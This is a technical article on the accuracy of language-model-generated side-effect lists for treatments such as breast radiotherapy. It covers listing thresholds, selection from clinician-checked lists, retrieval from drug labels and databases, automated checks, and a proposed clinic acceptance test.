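Suppose a grave effect occurs in 1 patient in 100. An early warning is worth 600 points to a patient who develops it, or 6 points on average over all patients. The same warning is worth 900 points, or 9 on average, if given to the doctor, who can do more with it. Suppose also that a mild effect occurs in half of all patients. Warning patients spares each one who develops it 4 points of worry, or 2 on average. In a doctor's checklist, the warning is worth only 1 point, or 0.5 on average, because the doctor would recognise the effect anyway.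 The penalties for false items, which are also invented, are highest for a grave effect in a patient leaflet, where it could frighten someone out of treatment.

| Item | Benefit if true (*b*) | Cost if false (*c*) | List it if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare grave effect, patient leaflet | 6 | 4 | 0.40 |
| Rare grave effect, clinician's checklist | 9 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Common mild effect, patient leaflet | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
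| Common mild effect, clinician's checklist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

With these numbers, a serious effect that has a 20% chance of being real belongs in the clinician's checklist but not in the leaflet, and a mild effect with the same chance belongs in neither. A tool for both clinicians and patients should therefore produce two lists and mark the doubtful items in the clinician's list.

The thresholds are sensitive to the guesses behind them. If the grave effect occurred in 1 patient in 1,000, *b* for the leaflet would fall from 6 to 0.6 and the threshold would rise from 0.40 to 0.87. Patients and clinicians should help set the values, since a developer has no special knowledge of how much a false heart warning frightens people.

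F1 contains hidden value judgements of the same kind. GPT-5.3's threshold of 34% for adding an item implies that the benefit of a true item is about 1.9 times the harm of a false one. Gemma's threshold of 19% implies a ratio of about 4.3. These ratios come from the models' own scores and are the same for every side effect, however serious. A builder who tunes a tool to maximise F1 accepts these ratios, probably without noticing.

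The rule also requires reliable probabilities. The cut-offs described earlier are based on recurrence counts and confidence ratings, which must be checked against expert judgements before they can be treated as probabilities. For example, a model might list cystitis as a side effect of breast radiotherapy in 14 of 20 attempts, but a clinician would put the chance that the treatment causes it near zero, below every threshold in the table.

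Listing a real effect also has drawbacks, because it takes up space and can bring on symptoms in patients who expect them. The benefit *b* should therefore be what remains after subtracting these drawbacks, which grow as the list gets longer. For a trivial effect at the end of a long list, *b* may be negative, and the tool should then leave the effect out even if *p* is 1. The law limits this reasoning when a doctor seeks a patient's consent, because the doctor has to disclose any risk they know to be real and material, whatever the value of *b*.

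## How to reduce the errors

The first remedy to try is having the model choose side effects from a checked list. When Seah and colleagues showed the seven models the 31 effects that clinicians had approved, precision and recall rose for every model. They ran this test once without specifying how many effects to list and once with a request for 20–30.

| Model | Free-form F1 | Selection: precision | Recall | F1 | Selection of 20–30: precision | Recall | F1 |
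|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| o4-mini | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
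| GPT-5.3 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

When the models picked from options that included the correct effects, recall for o4-mini and GPT-5.3 rose from about 0.6 to 0.87, so both recognised many effects that they did not list unprompted. Gemma still picked only about 10 effects, of which 9 were correct.

Asking for 20–30 effects lowered every model's F1 in free-form lists, but it mostly helped when the models were given a checked list. Mistral's recall nearly doubled with almost no loss of precision, because the checked list contained enough correct effects to fill the request. The request increased recall for every model except GPT-5.3, though Seah and colleagues describe the increase as consistent. Qwen's precision fell to 0.22, probably because it repeated itself. If all its correct items came from the checked list, removing repeats and items not on that list would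 leave about 21.5 correct effects among at most 31, a precision of at least 0.69.

Models pick too few options in other subjects too. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models on 1,604 questions that each had several correct options, in subjects such as law and biomedicine. Most models chose too few, and the best model, OpenAI's o3, chose exactly the right set 41.8% of the time. In a further test of three of the models, telling them how many options were correct raised the share of exactly right sets from 33.0% to 54.0%, but telling them only the average number across all questions lowered it to 27.3%. The range of 20–30 may therefore help less with treatments whose number of side effects varies more.

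### Comparison with listing everything

The selection scores look less impressive next to those of a program that prints all 31 effects for every patient. If 25 of them apply, this program has a precision of 25 ÷ 31, or 0.81, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.89. GPT-5.3 and o4-mini did about as well without a length request (0.88 and 0.89), and o4-mini did slightly better with one (0.91). The five small models did much worse without a length request, and only Mistral among them came close when given one.

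The comparison depends on how many effects apply:

| Effects that apply, out of 31 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 25 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Seah and colleagues do not report this baseline, but they published the reference file, so anyone can count the effects of each treatment and calculate it exactly.

Much of the gain in precision comes from giving the model a list of effects that mostly apply. If 25 of the 31 effects apply, a random pick is correct 81% of the time. LLaMA's precision rose by 0.72, from 0.15 to 0.87, but random picking would have raised it by 0.66, so the model's judgement added only about 0.06. GPT-5.3 kept about 22 of the 25 effects that applied and about 2 of the 6 that did not. With the length request, o4-mini kept 23 or 24 of the 25 and about 3 of the 6.

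Systems with the same F1 can also pose different risks. The program that prints everything includes six false effects, such as breast shrinkage after a mastectomy, but it never omits pericarditis, whereas many of the models do.

### Looking up the list instead

If the builder knows which treatment the patient had, the model doesn't need to select the side effects. Clinicians can decide once which of the 31 effects belong to each of the five treatments, which takes 155 yes-or-no decisions. A program then prints the right list. The model only has to find the treatment in the patient's record and, if the reader wants it, explain the effects in plain language.

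*Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (Ding, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of separation, in which ordinary software applies fixed rules and the model handles the wording. It describes a GPT-4o-based system that extracted treatment plans from hospital records with 99.4% accuracy. At that rate, about 6 patients in 1,000 would get a list based on the wrong treatment details. The system could query the hospital's databases, so a model that reads only a pasted summary may do worse.

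*An Automated Retrieval-Augmented Generation LLaMA-4 109B-based System...* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built on the same principle at the Mayo Clinic to evaluate radiotherapy plans. One program compares the radiation doses in a plan with the permitted limits, another finds similar past plans, and a model summarises the results. In their tests, the summaries always matched the programs' calculations. This shows that a model can report a program's output faithfully, but not that the output was clinically right.

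Neither selection nor look-up can produce an effect that is missing from the checked list. Shoulder stiffness is not among the 31, so no patient would read about it. The breast study could not reveal this problem, because its checked list and its reference came from the same clinicians. If a fuller reference contained 28 effects for a patient and the checked list covered 25 of them, recall could not exceed 25 ÷ 28, or 0.89, even with perfect selection.

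Free-form lists are still useful for finding such gaps. The builder can have several models write such lists for each treatment, then remove the effects already on the checked list and send the rest to clinicians. Any effect the clinicians accept goes on the checked list, and no patient sees the unreviewed suggestions.

### Retrieval from labels and guidelines

A checked list is practical for five breast treatments but not for thousands of drugs. For those, a builder can use retrieval, in which software finds relevant text and adds it to the prompt. It usually works like this:

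1. Split the drug labels, consent forms or guidelines into passages, and record which treatment and section each one comes from.
2. When a request arrives, keep only the passages about that treatment.
3. Rank them by how well they match the request, with extra weight for the most relevant sections.
4. Put the best passages in the prompt, and tell the model to list only the effects they mention and to cite a passage for each.

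*Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury* describes a system that answers questions about liver damage from drugs. The system follows these steps and gives the model the five best passages.

*RAG-based architectures for drug side effect retrieval using compact LLMs* (Nygren, Avcı and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores for side effects. The team connected two small models to a version of the SIDER database that stores drugs and side effects as a network of links. On 19,520 drug and side-effect pairs, Qwen-2.5-7B was right 99.95% of the time and LLaMA-3.1-8B 99.96%, which is about ten errors or fewer each. The same two models had the lowest free-form precision in the breast study.

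The result measures how well the database look-up works rather than what the models know about side effects. It also measures agreement with SIDER, so an answer that repeats one of SIDER's errors counts as correct. The main test used single pairs, which are easier than writing a complete list. In the reverse task, naming every drug linked to a given side effect, the network version returned exactly the right drugs. A version that searched ordinary text had an F1 of 99.18% and took 83 seconds per query, compared with 0.09 seconds for the network version.

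Retrieval also helped with contraindications. In *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications* (2025), no general model had an F1 above 0.66 without retrieval. With it, GPT-4o mini reached 0.97 on questions about pregnancy and slightly less on those about children's ages and drug interactions.

Long documents are harder to use than databases. *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) contains 17,223 questions about 700 American drug labels, written with advice from FDA reviewers. The labels averaged 46 passages each. On questions that a single section could answer, ten models averaged 22% accuracy from memory and 53% with the whole label. Given only the passage that contained the answer, they scored 78% to 82%. Accuracy also tended to be lower on longer labels.

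A builder has to find the right passages for the model, and this step is error-prone. The best search method Xiong and colleagues tested combined exact word matching with similarity of meaning. Its first result included 58% of the passages needed for single-section questions, and its top ten included 81%. A missed passage is especially harmful for a side-effect list because the answer will omit every effect that appears only in that passage. It may be safer to retrieve whole sections, have the model extract the effects from one section at a time and merge the results.

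The choice of label sections matters too. Rayeed and colleagues found that the label's "Contraindications" section contained only 2.6% of the contraindications they looked for, while the whole label contained 22.9%. Most of the others in the label were in sections on warnings or on particular groups of patients. Side effects can likewise be scattered across the boxed warning, the warnings section and the adverse reactions section.

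### When the source omits the fact

Retrieval cannot supply a fact that its source lacks, and it can make the answer worse. Rayeed and colleagues asked three models about contraindications, first with a passage from Wikipedia and research abstracts and then with one from the drug's label. Switching to the label passage raised accuracy from 40.0% to 55.8% on the 135 questions where the label included the right condition, but lowered it by 4.9 points on the other 211. The net gain over all 346 questions was about 3 points.

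The models chose the option for insufficient information more often when a passage did not mention the answer. A side-effect list has no such option. If a tool retrieves the British consent form for breast radiotherapy, which does not mention pericarditis, it could list every effect on the form and cite the form for each. The citations would make the list look thoroughly checked even though it omitted pericarditis.

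Using several sources reduces this risk, since one may contain what another lacks. The tool should also name the sources it searched, so that a clinician can see, for example, that it read one consent form and no guideline on heart effects. Rayeed and colleagues suggest checking, before the model answers, how precisely a passage names a condition. For side effects, a passage that mentions only "heart problems" would not count as support for pericarditis, and the tool would search further or ask a clinician.

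Databases need to be checked as carefully as documents. Experts reviewed how Ashhad and colleagues had converted the side effects in 50 drug labels to standard terms, and found that 948 of 980 conversions were correct. Ten of the 32 errors involved new or drug-specific terms missing from the standard vocabulary. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* notes that such databases are expensive to maintain and may fall behind clinical knowledge.

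### A rule based on anatomy

After the model has written a list, a program can check whether each effect involves an organ in the treated area. The program needs a table that links effects to organs and a table of the organs each treatment can reach. Radiotherapy protocols are a starting point for the second table, because they set dose limits for organs at risk. In the trials that Cui and colleagues used, the breast protocols covered the heart, lungs, skin, oesophagus and brachial plexus (the nerves to the arm). The prostate protocols covered the bladder and rectum, among others.

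A rule that deleted every effect outside the organs with limits in the breast protocols would remove cystitis, but it would wrongly remove fatigue, nausea and a low blood count, which are among the 31 approved effects. It would also lose rib fracture and hypothyroidism, because the protocols set no limits for the ribs or the thyroid. Clinicians therefore have to extend the table and mark the effects that can occur anywhere in the body.

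They also have to record the part of the body that the radiation damages, which may not be where the patient feels the symptom. Lymphoedema makes the arm swell, but the damage is in the lymph nodes and vessels near the armpit. The table applies the corrected rule to radiotherapy of the breast and nodes:

| Listed effect | Part affected | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Cystitis | Bladder | Flags it |
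| Blood in the urine | Urinary tract | Flags it |
| Hair loss on the head | Scalp | Flags it |
| Pneumonitis | Lung | Keeps it |
| Lymphoedema | Lymph nodes and vessels near the armpit | Keeps it |
| Hypothyroidism | Thyroid | Keeps it if the treatment included nodes above the collarbone |
| Fatigue | Whole body | Keeps it |
| Low blood count | Bone marrow | Keeps it, as a marked exception |

The program should remove flagged effects from the patient's version but show them to a clinician, because some may belong in a different list. For example, the patient may also have had chemotherapy that can cause cystitis.

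The rule catches the most embarrassing errors with almost no effort, but it doesn't catch false effects within the chest or missing effects. In the opening example, the chatbot listed five of the 25 reference effects and one false effect, cystitis. Removing cystitis raises precision from 0.83 to 1.00, but recall stays at 0.20 and F1 rises only from 0.32 to 0.33. No published study appears to have tested such a rule on lists written by models.

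### Questions about each item

The tool can also send the model a separate question about each effect, such as "Can radiotherapy to the left breast cause cystitis?" Using a new conversation for each question keeps the rest of the list from influencing the answer. If the questions cover only effects the model listed, they can reveal false items but not omissions, so the tool should also send questions about every effect on the checked list that the model left out, including pericarditis.

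The evidence for checking each option individually is mixed. When Xu and colleagues told three models to examine each option in turn within a single answer, the share of answers with exactly the right set of options fell slightly, from 33.0% to 30.5%. They also tried asking small open models a separate yes-or-no question about every option. This doubled the recall of a 7-billion-parameter version of Phi-3 from 0.36 to 0.72, compared with choosing options by their initial probabilities, but lowered its precision from 0.87 to 0.78. LLaMA-3-8B showed a similar pattern, but Bloomz-7B lost both precision and recall.

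Asking about each option separately also takes more computation. The yes-or-no method needed 15,517 runs of the model for 1,650 questions. Xu and colleagues developed a method that needs fewer runs, Choice Funnel, in which the model picks the most likely option, removes it and chooses again. "None of the above" is added to the options after the first pick, and the process stops if the model chooses it or if a probability threshold is reached. With Phi-3, Choice Funnel needed 6,339 runs and found the exact set of correct options more often (29.3% against 25.5%).

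A model that has learned a false association may repeat it when asked about it directly, so the tool should supply a source with each question. The model can then answer "supported", "contradicted" or "not mentioned" and quote the sentence it relied on. A program can confirm that the quoted sentence appears in the source. The tool should send effects marked "not mentioned" to a clinician instead of deleting them, because the source may be incomplete.

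### Review by a second model

A second model can review the whole list. A model from another company is preferable because it is less likely to share the first model's errors. But a strict reviewer may remove true effects. Xiong and colleagues compared a model's grading of 19 answers about drug labels with the majority view of human annotators. The annotators agreed with every answer the model accepted, but the model rejected a third of the answers they considered correct.

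The sample is small and the task was different, but the effect on a side-effect list could be large. If a reviewer removed a third of the correct effects from GPT-5.3's free-form lists, recall would fall from 0.60 to 0.40. The second model should therefore flag doubtful items and suggest missing ones, and the final decision on each should come from a person or a fixed source.

### Stating the treatment

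A model cannot tailor a list to a treatment that the prompt doesn't describe. A prompt for breast radiotherapy should state:

- the side of the body, and whether the target was part of the breast, the whole breast or the chest wall
- which groups of lymph nodes received radiation, if any
- the dose, the number of sessions and the date of the last one
- the technique, such as a breath hold or protons
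- any breast reconstruction
- other cancer treatments, in a separate field labelled as such

If the target or the nodes are missing from the record, the tool should prompt the user for them instead of guessing. Seah and colleagues showed that naming the treated area changes a model's list, but they did not show whether it makes the list more accurate. Requesting 20–30 effects did not make free-form lists more stable. For GPT-5.3, the overlap between lists generated with and without the treated area was 0.49 when the prompt requested 20–30 effects and 0.53 when it did not.

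Seah and colleagues also conclude that a checked list makes models more robust to such changes. They measured overlap only for free-form lists, however, because it would be artificially high when models choose from a fixed list. A builder should therefore test this directly, with pairs of records that differ in one detail and an expected result for each:

| Change to the record | Expected result |
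|---|---|
| None; run the same record twice | The same effects |
| "Left breast and supraclavicular nodes" becomes "left breast and nodes above the collarbone" | The same effects |
| Whole breast becomes chest wall after a mastectomy without reconstruction | Breast shrinkage disappears |
| Nodes in the armpit added | Lymphoedema appears, if it was not already listed |
| Chemotherapy with cyclophosphamide added | No change to the radiotherapy list |
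| Treated area removed | The tool asks for it |

Unlike an overlap ratio, this test separates the changes that should happen from those that should not. The first row shows how much the lists vary by chance.

### An acceptance test for a clinic

A clinic should test the complete system on its own records before using the tool. There appears to be no published acceptance test for side-effect lists, so the numbers below are proposals that clinicians should adjust.

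The sample has to be large enough to detect rare failures. If a tool makes no serious error in *n* independent lists, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* (the upper 95% confidence limit). For 21 patients, as in the breast study, the exact limit is 13%. For 300 lists without a serious error, the limit is 1%. If those include 60 lists for each of the five treatments, the limit for any one treatment is 5%. The records should vary in wording and completeness, and should not include any used to develop the tool.

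Clinicians should name the grave effects for each treatment before the test. For breast and node radiotherapy, these might be pericarditis, cardiovascular disease, pneumonitis, cancer caused by radiation and brachial plexopathy. The tool then has to meet these conditions:

| Check | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Grave omissions | None in 300 lists |
| Implausible items | None in 300 lists |
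| Precision and recall | Higher F1 than printing the whole checked list, for each treatment |
| Paired records | The expected result for every pair |
| Records without a treated area | The tool asks every time |
| Sources | Every item has a source that supports it |

If a model selects the effects, the list would probably fail the first condition. The highest recall in the breast study was 0.94, for o4-mini. If it independently missed each of five grave effects 6% of the time, about 27% of its lists would omit at least one. A builder can avoid this by having the program add the treatment's grave effects, whatever the model selects.

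Automatic scoring should not replace human review. *Multizentrische Evaluation eines medizinisches LLMs in der Radioonkologie*, from the German radiation oncology society (DEGRO), describes a multicentre study in which reviewers judge answers from a model and from clinical experts without knowing which is which. They rate the quality and harmfulness of each answer and say whether they can recognise its origin. A clinic could review a mixture of side-effect lists from the tool and from its own staff in the same way.

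Two clinicians should review each list independently, and a third should settle disagreements. Before seeing the list, the reviewers should write down the serious effects they expect, because a fluent but incomplete list could make them overlook what is missing. They should also judge whether each unsupported item is true, and add the true ones to the checked list.

If the tool fails, the builder should fix the cause and test the tool on new records. Repeating the test on the same 300 records until the tool passes would show only that it now handles those cases.

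The clinic should repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt, the search software or the checked list changes. Even a newer model may do worse. In Xu and colleagues' test, Claude 3 Sonnet chose the exact set of options 36.5% of the time, while the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 32.2% of the time. In Xiong and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 was less accurate than GPT-5.1 (42% against 46%) on questions that required two sections of a label.

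A company may also update a remote model without telling its users, so the clinic should keep using the same model version where the company allows it, and regularly check a smaller sample of lists. If the share of lists with serious errors had risen to 5%, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one such list.
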